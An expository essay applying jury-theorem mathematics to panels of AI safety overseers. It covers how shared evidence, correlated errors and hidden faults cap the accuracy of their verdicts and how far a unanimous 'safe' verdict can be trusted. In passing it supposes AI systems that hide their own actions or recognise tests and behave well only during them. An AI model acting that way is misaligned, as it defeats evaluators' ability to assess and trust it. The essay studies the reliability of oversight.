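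Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the premise with six levels of competence. The levels 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 occur with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A single judge is right 57% of the time. The easy problems have a total probability of 0.65, which is the limit for a large group:

| Number of judges | Six-level distribution | Condorcet's model, competence 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
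| 1 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 9 | 0.608 | 0.668 |
| 25 | 0.627 | 0.761 |
| Limit | 0.650 | 1 |

A regulator could not work out the ceiling on a group's accuracy from one judge's track record. A judge who is right 57% of the time might have a 57% chance of being right on every problem, and a large enough group of such judges would be almost infallible. Or the judge might be certain to be right on 57% of problems and certain to be wrong on the rest. A thousand such judges would do no better than one, because they would all give the same verdict on each problem.

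### When more judges do harm

Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example with two equally common types of problem. Each judge is right with probability 0.99 on one type and 0.49 on the other, so a single judge is right 74% of the time. A very large group is almost always right on the first type and almost always wrong on the second, so its accuracy is only about 50%. The verdicts are independent given the problem, and each judge is competent on average. But competence does not tend to exceed one half, which would require each level above one half to be at least as likely as the level equally far below it. Here 0.49 has a probability of one half and 0.51 has a probability of zero.

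Adding judges greatly reduces accuracy only when the group is very large. Three judges are slightly better than one, with an accuracy of 0.742, because they remove nearly all errors on the easy problems. Accuracy is 0.738 with nine judges and 0.710 with a hundred and one. It takes about ten thousand judges to bring it down to 0.51, and no one will ever appoint that many overseers. But if each judge's chance of being right on the hard problems is 0.3 instead of 0.49, accuracy falls even in small groups, from 0.645 for one judge to 0.55 for nine.

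Dietrich and Spiekermann regard the values 0.99 and 0.49 as artificial, since realistic distributions would usually cover a range that is symmetric around one half. That defence is only partly convincing, because a distribution can cover the whole range from 0 to 1 and still have a peak just below one half without a matching peak just above it. Adding overseers can also reduce accuracy when most problems are easy. Suppose overseers have a competence of 0.95 on the 60% of problems where any danger is plain, and 0.4 on the other 40%, where a shared assumption misleads them. One overseer is right 73% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 71% of the time, and accuracy approaches 60% as more overseers are added.

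Even when both premises hold, the theorem guarantees only that accuracy rises on average over all problems. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that judges might do badly when a very specific claim is true, because such a claim seems unlikely beforehand and is therefore hard to recognise as true. Overseers deciding whether an AI system can carry out one particular kind of attack might usually miss the ability when it is there, and almost never wrongly conclude that it is there when it is not. In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this does not threaten their premise, which allows judges to be incompetent some of the time.

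The reply preserves the theorem but would not reassure anyone worried about missing a dangerous system. Suppose four in five systems are safe, and each overseer has a competence of 0.6 on safe systems and 0.4 on dangerous ones. Both premises can hold, and majority accuracy rises from 0.56 with one overseer to 0.64 with nine. It approaches 0.8 as the panel grows, because a very large panel clears almost every system and four in five are safe. The share of dangerous systems that the majority catches falls from 40% with one overseer to 27% with nine, and approaches zero.

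### Why independence and competence rarely hold together

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that a simple argument for Condorcet's two premises, competence and independence, supports them for different things. Judges in criminal courts are right in most trials, so they are competent in a trial picked at random from a large class. Their verdicts are independent in one particular trial, because once its evidence and all its other circumstances are fixed, nothing remains that could correlate them.

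Holding more facts fixed makes it more plausible that judges are independent, but less plausible that they are competent in every case those facts allow. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in security footage. A juror who pays attention to that evidence will probably reach the wrong verdict. Jurors may be very reliable over a year of trials and still be nearly always wrong in trials like this one.

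Dietrich argues that an observer usually cannot check whether the judges are competent on the case at hand, and that doing so may be even harder than finding the right verdict. Suppose that an AI system's test results look very reassuring. The observer can predict that nearly every overseer will clear it. The overseers' competence on this problem is then close to 1 if the system is safe and close to 0 if it is dangerous. The observer could tell which only by knowing whether the system is dangerous, and in that case would not need the overseers.

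Competence is easier to defend over a broad class of cases. Dietrich argues that widespread incompetence would be unstable, because anyone who noticed being wrong more often than right could reverse every verdict. But judges have to find out when they were wrong, and overseers may seldom do so. If a regulator blocks a system, nobody may ever learn whether it was safe, and if the regulator clears a dangerous one, the danger may take years to appear. Reversal also works only for a class of cases in which the judge is mostly wrong. A judge who is right on 60% of problems and wrong on 40% cannot tell which verdicts to reverse. The argument therefore makes it plausible that judges are right more often than not overall, but it doesn't establish the mirror-image comparison at each level of competence.

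When everything the judges share is held fixed, very little may also be left to chance. If judges have all their evidence in common and are perfectly rational, accidents such as a bad night's sleep don't affect their verdicts, so each judge is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong on any given problem. An additional judge can contribute less as the judges become better and more alike.

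Nobody could list every common cause of a set of verdicts, but Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of their theorem that does not require a list. It applies when judges are *interchangeable* for an observer, which means that any pattern of right and wrong verdicts is as probable as the same pattern with the judges' names shuffled. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that an unlimited supply of such verdicts behaves as though a number α between 0 and 1 were drawn at random, and each judge were then right with probability α, independently of the others. In a large group, α is the share of judges who are right. If α tends to exceed 1/2, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of judges and approaches the probability that α is above 1/2, plus half the probability that α equals 1/2.

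This version of the theorem is convenient, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, its probabilities describe what the observer knows about the group rather than the group itself. A regulator who knew nothing about nine overseers could use this version, but the result would change once the regulator learned that some of them had never tested such a system before.

### The two ceilings compared

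Dietrich and List's model is a special case in which the problem consists only of the state and the evidence. Their judges lean towards the ideal reading of any evidence, so a problem is easy when that reading is true, hard when the evidence is misleading, and never borderline. The probability of an easy problem is then *c*, the reliability of the evidence, averaged here over dangerous and safe systems.

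When judges also share methods and circumstances, they may lean away from the ideal reading. Let *a* be the proportion of cases with a true ideal reading in which the judges nevertheless lean towards the wrong verdict. Let *b* be the proportion of cases with misleading evidence in which they lean towards the right verdict, because a shared mistake happens to cancel the fault in the evidence. Leaving borderline problems aside, the limit is

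*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*b*.

With *a* and *b* both zero, this is the ceiling from 2004.

For example, suppose that the evidence about an AI system is reliable 90% of the time, and that all overseers use a threat model that considers only misuse by outsiders. The developer's logs sometimes contain signs that the system hides its own actions, and the overseers treat these signs as harmless. If the shared threat model makes them lean the wrong way in a third of the cases with reliable evidence, and they follow the evidence whenever it is misleading, the problem is easy in 60% of cases. Suppose also that each overseer has a competence of 0.8 on easy problems and 0.2 on hard ones. The majority's accuracy is then as follows:

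| Number of overseers | No shared mistake | Shared mistake in a third of the cases with reliable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.579 |
| 9 | 0.884 | 0.596 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 0.600 |

Going from one overseer to nine raises the majority's accuracy by 14 percentage points without the shared mistake and by less than 4 with it. Perfectly reliable evidence would raise the limit only to 0.67 if the overseers still misread a third of it, while a correct threat model applied to the existing evidence would raise it to 0.9. If the threat model misled them in more than four ninths of the cases where the evidence is reliable, most problems would be hard, and each additional pair of overseers would make the majority less accurate.

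Shared mistakes can lead a group to the right answer in a single case where the evidence is misleading, as when an unfounded suspicion of all AI systems leads overseers to reject a dangerous one that looked safe. But if the ideal reading of the evidence names the more probable state, shared mistakes cannot make the group more reliable on average than the evidence allows, because the bound on every procedure that uses the evidence still applies. The exception is a method that carries information of its own, such as a threat model based on the failures of similar systems, and that information belongs with the evidence.

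The two ceilings clearly differ in mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers mathematicians who vote on whether a conjecture is true. Logic settles the answer, so an ideal reasoner would never be wrong, and the ceiling set by the evidence is 1. Real mathematicians can still lean the wrong way together, for instance because the conjecture holds in every case they have tried, and adding more voters would not correct the error.

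### Judges who are not equally good

The New Jury Theorem assumes that all judges have the same competence on any given problem. This is false of overseers, which differ in staff, experience and computing power. Without the assumption, the theorem no longer guarantees that the majority's accuracy rises steadily as judges are added. A version of its limit still holds, as with common evidence, and depends on whether the judges' *average* competence on each problem settles above 1/2.

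Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, review results showing that, among juries of the same size and average competence, the one whose members are all equally competent is the least likely to reach a correct majority, as long as the average is not too close to one half. Three judges with a competence of 0.7 reach a correct majority with probability 0.784. Judges with competences of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average, and their majority is always right. Arrhenius and Markström warn against reading this as an advantage of variety, since the two perfect judges form a correct majority by themselves.

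Variety does help when different judges find different problems hard. Suppose a third of the overseers from the earlier example keep their shared threat model, which misleads them in 30% of all cases. Another third use one that fails in a different 30%, and the rest use one that fails in the remaining 30% in which the evidence is reliable. Each overseer's average accuracy is still 0.56. But whenever the evidence is reliable, two thirds of the overseers now have a competence of 0.8 and one third have 0.2, for an average of 0.6. The limit rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and nine overseers, three with each threat model, are right 71% of the time instead of 60%.

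With only two threat models, each used by half of the overseers, the limit would stay at 0.6. Some overseers would lean the wrong way in twice as many cases, and the group would split evenly in those cases. The gain also depends on the threat models failing in different cases, since three threat models that all omit the same danger are no better than one.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter describes how to make accuracy rise steadily with group size again when some judges are better than others. For a group of any size, they draw the members at random from a fixed pool of judges who are each right more often than not. A larger group is then no longer a smaller group with weaker members added, and in Condorcet's setting accuracy again rises with size. Random selection suits juries better than AI oversight, where a government would presumably consult the most capable evaluators first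 and add less experienced ones only to enlarge the panel.

Another reply is that nobody knows who the better judges are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this reply as a defence of democracy. A university degree, for example, might be a poor guide to competence, and excluding people without one might lower the group's competence. Citizens can also object that excluding them is unfair. But an overseer has no comparable right to a vote on whether an AI system is safe, and a regulator can test overseers on systems with known flaws before deciding how many to consult.

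Competence may also depend on the size of the group. According to the encyclopedia, members of a large body can feel less responsible and put in less effort. If nine judges rely on each other and each one's competence drops from 0.7 to 0.6, the probability that their majority is right is 0.733 even in Condorcet's model, which is lower than the 0.784 for three judges who stay at 0.7.

A fixed time budget has a similar effect. Arrhenius and Markström compare one judge who uses all the available time with three who split it equally. In their simplest model, competence starts at one half and grows in proportion to the time spent. If the whole budget would bring one judge to a competence of 0.8, each of the three reaches only 0.6, and their majority is right with probability 0.648. To beat the single judge on a small budget, the three would have to learn more than twice as fast, for instance by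 teaching one another. The model ignores correlation between the judges, and common causes would usually make the two extra judges even less useful.

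## How much a unanimous verdict proves

Before the overseers vote, a regulator can use the ceiling on the group's accuracy to judge how reliable its verdict can be. Once nine overseers have all said "safe", the regulator needs to know how likely it is that the system is dangerous anyway. That probability depends partly on how common dangerous systems are. If nearly every system is safe, an overseer that always says "safe" is nearly always right, but its verdict carries no information.

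### How verdicts change the odds

The calculation is simplest with odds. If one system in ten is dangerous, the odds that a given system is safe are 9 to 1. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after a set of verdicts are these odds multiplied by the verdicts' *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that a safe system would receive those verdicts divided by the probability that a dangerous one would.

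Under Condorcet's premises, an overseer with a competence of 0.7 clears a safe system with probability 0.7 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. Each "safe" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 7/3. Nine of them multiply the odds by about 2,050 and leave a 0.005% chance of danger, and enough additional "safe" verdicts would bring that chance arbitrarily close to zero.

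Dietrich and List derive the ratio for common evidence in their Theorem 5, which assumes that reading competence, *p*, is the same for every body of evidence. Let *m* be the number of "safe" verdicts minus the number of "dangerous" ones, and let K be [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^*m*. The verdicts are K times as probable if the ideal reading of the evidence is "safe" as they are if it is "dangerous". The ideal reading is "safe" with probability *c*(safe) for a safe system and 1 − *c*(dangerous) for a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio is therefore

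[*c*(safe)K + 1 − *c*(safe)] / [(1 − *c*(dangerous))K + *c*(dangerous)].

As the margin *m* grows, K grows without limit and the ratio approaches *c*(safe) / (1 − *c*(dangerous)), which is the ratio for someone who knows only that the ideal reading is "safe". As more judges agree, an observer's confidence therefore approaches the level that the ideal reading alone would justify, but goes no higher (their Corollary 2), because the verdicts can show which way the evidence points but not whether it is misleading.

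Suppose that *c* is 0.9 in both states and reading competence is 0.7. The ratio cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds of safety cannot rise above 81 to 1. From a 10% prior probability of danger, unanimous "safe" verdicts leave these chances that the system is dangerous:

| Number of "safe" verdicts | Condorcet's model | Common evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.4% |
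| 9 | 0.005% | 1.2% |
| Limit | 0 | 1.2% |

After nine verdicts, adding any number of others would lower the chance of danger by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The comparison slightly favors Condorcet's model, because overseers who read this evidence with a competence of 0.7 are right only 66% of the time. But a regulator who put 0.66 into Condorcet's model would still get a 0.03% chance of danger, about a fortieth of the correct figure.

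The cap also applies to alarms. Nine or even nine thousand "dangerous" verdicts would raise the chance of danger only from 10% to 50%, because false alarms about the many safe systems are as common as true alarms about the few dangerous ones.

### Reasonable doubt and release rules

Dietrich and List apply their result to a court that convicts only if the probability of guilt, given the jury's vote, exceeds a threshold such as 95%. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and *c* is 0.9, a unanimous "guilty" vote can never make guilt more than 90% probable, so even a jury of ten million could not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt at the 95% threshold. In Condorcet's model, a unanimous jury can always meet the threshold if it is large enough.

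This result holds only if the court is stricter than its jurors. If the ideal observer's threshold for voting "guilty" is 95%, learning that the ideal reading is "guilty" makes guilt more than 95% probable, and a large enough jury can satisfy the court. Conviction becomes impossible when the jurors have a lower standard than the court or start from a higher prior probability of guilt.

Suppose a regulator releases an AI system only if the chance of danger is below 0.1%. Nine "safe" verdicts leave a chance twelve times too high, so the regulator would have to refuse release however many overseers agreed. With a 10% prior, the regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 111, but the existing evidence provides only 9. Eliminating false alarms would lower the chance of danger only to 1.1%. Dangerous systems would have to produce reassuring evidence less than 0.8% of the time, instead of the current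 10%, for the regulator to approve release. The existing evidence would be enough only for a system whose prior probability of danger was already below about 0.9%.

The regulator could instead tell overseers to say "safe" only if the evidence puts the chance of danger below 0.1%. A large majority for "safe" would then justify release, but the evidence might never be strong enough for them to say it. In the earlier example with alarming, mixed and reassuring results, even reassuring ones leave a 1.7% chance of danger if one system in ten is dangerous.

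Developers' release criteria may not mention the probability of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's requirement that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. Turning that test score into a probability of danger requires knowing how often dangerous systems pass. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) conjectures that very high confidence would be hard to reach even for the separate claims in a safety case, and harder still for the whole argument.

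*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reaches a similar limit with an argument that doesn't involve voting. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million. By the same reasoning, if a system is dangerous one time in ten when the argument for its safety is flawed, meeting the 0.1% rule requires the chance of a flaw to be below 1%, however reassuring the argument is. The paper cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and notes that many flawed papers are never retracted.

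The formula takes the chance of a flaw as given, but a long run of identical verdicts can itself be a sign of a flaw.

### When agreement suggests a fault

Twenty-five overseers with a reading competence of 0.7 would all agree with the ideal reading only once in about 7,500 cases. A regulator who received twenty-five identical verdicts would reasonably wonder whether the overseers were working as assumed. Theorem 5 rules out this possibility by assuming that their competence is known and that they share only the evidence.

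*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models such suspicions by adding a rare hidden fault. In its first example, archaeologists find a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong three times in ten. However, one pot in a hundred comes from a manufacturer who added the element, and these pots test positive nine times in ten whatever their origin. After five positive results in a row, the pot is 95% likely to be British. Further positive results make contamination more plausible and so lower that probability, to 62% after twenty and eventually back toward 50%.

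The second example is a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. Suppose that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable, and each agreeing witness after the third makes it less probable. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

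A similar model for overseers might include a 5% chance of a shared fault that makes every overseer say "safe". Without the fault, each overseer independently clears a safe system with probability 0.8 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. One system in ten is dangerous, as before. Unanimous "safe" verdicts then have these effects:

| Number of "safe" verdicts | Chance of a shared fault | Chance of danger |
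|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 84% | 8.4% |

The chance of danger is lowest after four unanimous verdicts and then rises. Four working overseers all clear a safe system 41% of the time, but twenty do so only about 1% of the time. A panel with the fault is unanimous every time, so as the panel grows, the fault becomes the most likely explanation for unanimity. Because a faulty panel's verdicts carry no information about the system, the chance of danger returns towards the original 10%.

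In Theorem 5, an overseer reads reassuring evidence as "safe" with probability 0.7 whether it came from a safe system or a dangerous one, so misleading evidence produces no more agreement than sound evidence. More "safe" verdicts make it less likely that the evidence points to danger, but they do not help show whether reassuring evidence is misleading. The chance of danger therefore levels off at 1.2%.

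Dietrich and List restrict Theorem 5 to equal reading competence for simplicity, and describe the general case as essentially analogous. But in the general case, a larger unanimous verdict can be weaker evidence of safety than a smaller one. Suppose that 5% of safe systems and 5% of dangerous ones produce spotless test results, which each overseer reads as "safe" with probability 0.95. Another 85% of safe systems and 5% of dangerous ones produce ordinary reassuring results, and the rest produce alarming results. Overseers read ordinary and alarming results correctly with probability 0.7. The evidence has a reliability of 0.9 in both states. Yet the chance of danger is 2.6% after four unanimous "safe" verdicts and 5.4% after nine, because the additional verdicts make it more likely that the results were spotless, and spotless results are equally common among safe and dangerous systems.

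A fault may also be more common among dangerous systems, for instance because some of them recognise tests and behave well during them. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of contaminated pots were British, a long run of positive results would bring the probability that a pot was British to 80%, not 50%. In the model of overseers, if the fault affects 20% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones, the chance of danger is 11% after nine "safe" verdicts, slightly higher than before anyone voted, and 27% after twenty.

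In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), Littlewood and Wright found a related reversal in the assessment of safety-critical software. They combined a statistical argument from testing with a formal proof that the software meets its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other examples, an entirely favourable second argument left an assessor less confident than the first argument alone. An error in the specification can undermine both arguments, because it can also affect the standard used to judge the tests. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals occur when real experts judge real systems.

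A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, raises the same doubt about the line-ups. It objects that Gunn and colleagues had no data from actual line-ups and that their conclusion seems to depend heavily on assuming independence. Real cases may also have too few witnesses for confidence to fall. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides some evidence that unanimous errors occur. Its panel of four AI models gave unanimous answers that were marked wrong on 6 of 198 science questions, two of them only because of grading errors. But nobody has measured how often a shared fault makes every overseer of an AI system say "safe".

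The size of the reversal also depends on how often working overseers disagree. If they clear safe systems with probability 0.98 instead of 0.8, the chance of danger is about 0.7% after four or ten "safe" verdicts and 0.8% after twenty. For a panel of nine good overseers, a possible fault therefore mainly makes confidence stop rising early. Confidence falls noticeably only if a properly working panel would be unlikely to agree unanimously.

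### What an objection adds

In Theorem 5, an objection reduces the margin and so makes it slightly less certain that the evidence points to safety. If eight of nine overseers say "safe", the chance of danger is still 1.2%, and if seven do, it is 1.4%. Dietrich and List show that a very large panel split *p* to 1 − *p* supports the same confidence as a unanimous one. If *p*, the reading competence, is 0.7, a regulator should expect a hundred overseers to split 70–30, with thirty misreading the evidence.

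When overseers may share a fault, one objection can make danger much less likely. In the earlier example, ten "safe" verdicts left a 3.5% chance of danger, but nine "safe" verdicts and one "dangerous" leave only 0.006%. The drop is this large because the fault would have prevented any objection, so a single one rules it out. If the fault instead made each overseer say "safe" with probability 0.95, the chance of danger would be 2.5% with no objections, 0.6% with one and 0.2% with two, but would rise again with a third.

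Gunn and colleagues connect this effect to a Talmudic rule for the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if the judges condemned him unanimously. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges. In the model, each judge condemns a guilty defendant with probability 0.75 and an innocent one with probability 0.14, but in a biased trial both probabilities are 0.95. If one trial in a hundred is biased and half of all defendants are guilty, a vote of 20 to 3 makes guilt 99% probable, while a vote of 23 to 0 makes it only 59% probable. A commenter on Gelman's blog disputes this reading of the Talmud, saying that the passage is usually taken to mean that a court should stay open to new evidence. The reason given in the passage is that the court must wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

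Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that laypeople should often trust a scientific theory more if a few experts reject it than if none do. This is because unanimity can be a sign of groupthink, where experts adopt the majority's opinion without examining the evidence. In an example with 100 experts and a 1% prior probability of groupthink, support for the theory is strongest when 95 accept it, and acceptance by all 100 supports it about as much as acceptance by 86. Dellsén excludes claims on which experts could hardly be wrong, such as that the Earth is round. Keeping each AI overseer's verdict hidden from the others would protect against groupthink, but not against a fault in the developer's materials.

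An objection is reassuring only if a shared fault would have made the objection less likely. If a panel appoints one member to argue against every release, that member will object whether or not the other overseers share a fault, so the objection gives the regulator no reason to trust their agreement. The regulator should also consider the reason for an objection. If an overseer objects because the system failed a new test, that result is evidence the others may not have seen, and it could outweigh all their verdicts.

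## Correlation between judges and the effective number of votes

Analysts often allow for shared influences by replacing the number of judges with a smaller *effective number*. Nine overseers whose verdicts are correlated might count as four or five independent ones. The effective number is easy to calculate and describes how much a group's vote varies. But it does not determine the ceiling on the majority's accuracy, which can differ between groups with the same correlation.

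### The variance of the vote

Let *u* be the probability that a single judge is right, averaged over whatever evidence and circumstances the judges may share. The *correlation* between two equally accurate judges, *r*, compares how often both are right with how often both would be right if they were independent:

*r* = [P(both right) − *u*²] / [*u*(1 − *u*)].

The correlation between two judges is 0 if they are right independently of each other, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In the earlier example of overseers who recognise dangerous systems more easily than safe ones, each overseer is right with probability 0.75 and any two are both right with probability 0.585, so the correlation is 0.12.

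This correlation measures whether judges tend to be right or wrong together, which differs from how often they vote the same way. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) mentions two voters who are never wrong, so their errors have zero covariance even though their votes always match.

To find the effective number, score each judge 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each score has variance *u*(1 − *u*), and each pair of scores has covariance *ru*(1 − *u*). The variance of the total is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of judges who are right:

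*u*(1 − *u*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

For *k* independent judges the variance would be *u*(1 − *u*)/*k*. The two are equal when

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

which is the effective number of votes. If some pairs are more correlated than others, *r* is the average over all pairs.

As a panel adds judges, the effective number of votes approaches 1/*r*. Aksu (2026) calculates in *Odds Law* that with a correlation of *r* = 0.1, the vote share of a committee of a thousand is about as variable as that of ten independent voters. With a correlation of 0.2, nine judges count as 3.5 independent votes, and adding more judges can never raise the total above five. The second judge adds 0.67 of an independent vote, and the tenth adds 0.11.

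Survey statisticians use the same formula. People on one street tend to resemble each other, so twenty interviews there are less informative than twenty spread across the country. Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) calls the factor by which this increases the variance the design effect. For equal clusters of *n* interviews it is about 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. If *r* is 0.05, twenty interviews on one street are worth about ten independent ones.

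Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied experts whose errors in estimating an unknown quantity are correlated. They found that a group of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on the group's precision "tend to be remarkably low". Each added source can quickly become less valuable, and the total value can level off well below that of perfect information.

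The effective number is more informative about estimates than about votes. If experts' errors are normally distributed with the same variance and the same correlation, the average of their estimates is exactly as precise as the average of *k* independent estimates. The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often the share of right verdicts falls below one half, which the variance of that share does not determine on its own.

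### Slower convergence or a lower ceiling

Correlation can slow the rise of a group's accuracy toward 100% without preventing it. The overseers with a correlation of 0.12 are more likely right than wrong about both dangerous and safe systems. If nothing else affects their verdicts jointly, the majority of a large enough group of them is almost always right. A majority vote of nine such overseers is right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for nine independent judges who are each right 75% of the time.

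The ceiling falls below 1 only if some shared circumstances make judges more likely to be wrong than right. If no problem is borderline, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that shared circumstances push competence below one half, as in the New Jury Theorem. Aksu's Theorem 7.2 is a recent statement of this limit.

Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, state that when judges are interchangeable, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 if and only if the judges' competence, given the public information about the case, exceeds one half with probability 1. They also show that strong correlation alone can prevent this. Expressed as a correlation, their bound is 1 − 1/(2*u*), where *u* is the probability that each judge is right. If each judge is right 75% of the time and the correlation stays above one third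 as the group grows, the majority's accuracy cannot tend to 1.

A correlation below the bound leaves the ceiling undetermined. Suppose that shared circumstances give judges a competence of either 0.95 or 0.55, with equal probability. Each judge is right 75% of the time, the correlation is 0.21, and the ceiling is 1. Now suppose instead that competence is 0.85 in four cases out of five and 0.35 in the fifth. Each judge is still right 75% of the time, and the correlation is still 0.21, but the ceiling is 0.8. The common-evidence model, with evidence of reliability 0.9 and a reading competence of 0.7, has a much lower correlation, 0.064, and a ceiling of 0.9:

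| Number of judges | Competence 0.95 or 0.55 (*r* = 0.21) | Competence 0.85 or 0.35 (*r* = 0.21) | Common evidence (*r* = 0.064) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.660 |
| 9 | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| 25 | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.886 |
| 101 | 0.922 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

In the first two groups, the effective number cannot exceed 4.7. Five independent judges with a competence of 0.75 would reach a correct majority 90% of the time, but as judges are added, the first group's majority accuracy approaches 100% and the second's approaches 80%. A regulator who put the effective number into Condorcet's formula would therefore underestimate the first group's accuracy and overestimate the second's.

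The table also shows that a higher ceiling may not help a small panel. The group whose ceiling is 0.8 is more accurate than the group whose ceiling is 1 with three to thirteen judges, and less accurate from fifteen judges on. A few judges with a competence of 0.85 can remove most errors in the easier cases, while a panel of judges with a competence of 0.55 needs hundreds of members to be reliable.

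How often shared circumstances mislead most judges depends on how competence varies. In one of Aksu's models, each judge makes a mistake when the weighted sum of a shared disturbance and a private one passes a threshold, and both disturbances are normally distributed. The shared disturbance is occasionally large enough to mislead most judges, so the ceiling on the majority's accuracy is below 100% however small the shared part of the sum is. If each judge is right 75% of the time, the ceiling is about 98% when a tenth of the sum's variance is shared and 89% when three tenths is shared. Assuming that shared circumstances never mislead most judges is therefore a strong assumption, even when the correlation is small.

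### Better readers are more correlated

When judges read the same evidence, improving their skill raises the correlation between them. With evidence of reliability *c* and reading competence *p*, the correlation is

*r* = *c*(1 − *c*)(2*p* − 1)² / [*u*(1 − *u*)],

where *u* is *cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). Poor readers often misread the evidence for private reasons, which keeps their errors apart. Good readers make few such mistakes, so most of their remaining errors come from misleading evidence, which affects all of them at once. With *c* at 0.9, the figures are:

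| Reading competence | Correlation | How often two judges agree | Effective number of nine judges | Accuracy of the majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.064 | 58% | 5.9 | 0.821 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 68% | 3.8 | 0.884 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 82% | 2.2 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.900 |

The majority vote of nine perfect readers is more accurate than that of the nine poor readers, even though the perfect readers count as only one effective vote and the poor readers count as almost six. A regulator who chose overseers only for low correlation would therefore prefer the poor readers. Correlation measures how little the extra judges add to the first one, which may already be very good.

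High agreement between overseers can therefore mean that they are skilled and have read the same evidence. Two judges with a reading competence of 0.9 agree 82% of the time whether the evidence is reliable in 90% of cases or in all of them, because their agreement depends only on how they read it. Their correctness is uncorrelated if the evidence is always reliable, but has a correlation of 0.39 if it is reliable in 90% of cases. Only comparing their verdicts with the truth can distinguish the two situations.

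### What pairwise correlations leave open

Even for a panel of three, the judges' accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.2. All three could be right in 45% of cases, exactly two in another 45%, and none in the remaining 10%. The majority would then be right 90% of the time, compared with 84% for three independent judges. But all three could instead be right in 55% of cases, exactly two in 15%, and exactly one in 30%. The majority would then be right only 70% of the time, less often than a single judge.

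The difference comes from how the errors are grouped. Errors do the most damage when exactly two of the three judges are wrong, because two errors are enough to make the majority wrong. They do less damage when one judge is wrong alone, since the other two outvote that judge, or when all three are wrong together, since the third error doesn't change the result.

Serguei Kaniovski drew attention to this gap in 2010. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, a review by Braha and de Aguiar (2026), credits him with showing that different patterns of dependence can produce very different majority accuracies even when competence and pairwise correlations are the same. He derived two contrasting jury theorems from different assumptions about the missing information, and calculated the best and worst accuracy compatible with the known competence and correlations. The range from 70% to 90% is an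 example of such bounds.

In *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting*, Berg (1996) modeled votes with a version of the binomial distribution that includes pairwise correlation. He concluded that if the correlation is fairly strong, adding voters is not guaranteed to make the majority more accurate.

Krishna Ladha had proved a weaker but more general guarantee in 1992. It requires only the judges' average accuracy and the covariances between pairs. As Arrhenius and Markström state the theorem, it is equivalent to saying that the probability of a correct majority is at least

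(*u* − 1/2)² / [(*u* − 1/2)² + V],

where *u* is the average accuracy, assumed to be above one half, and V is the variance of the share of right verdicts. If V goes to zero as the group grows and *u* stays fixed, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. If the correlation stays at 0.21 and *u* is 0.75, the guarantee rises only to 61%. The two groups in the earlier table approach 100% and 80%, so the theorem holds for both but says little about either.

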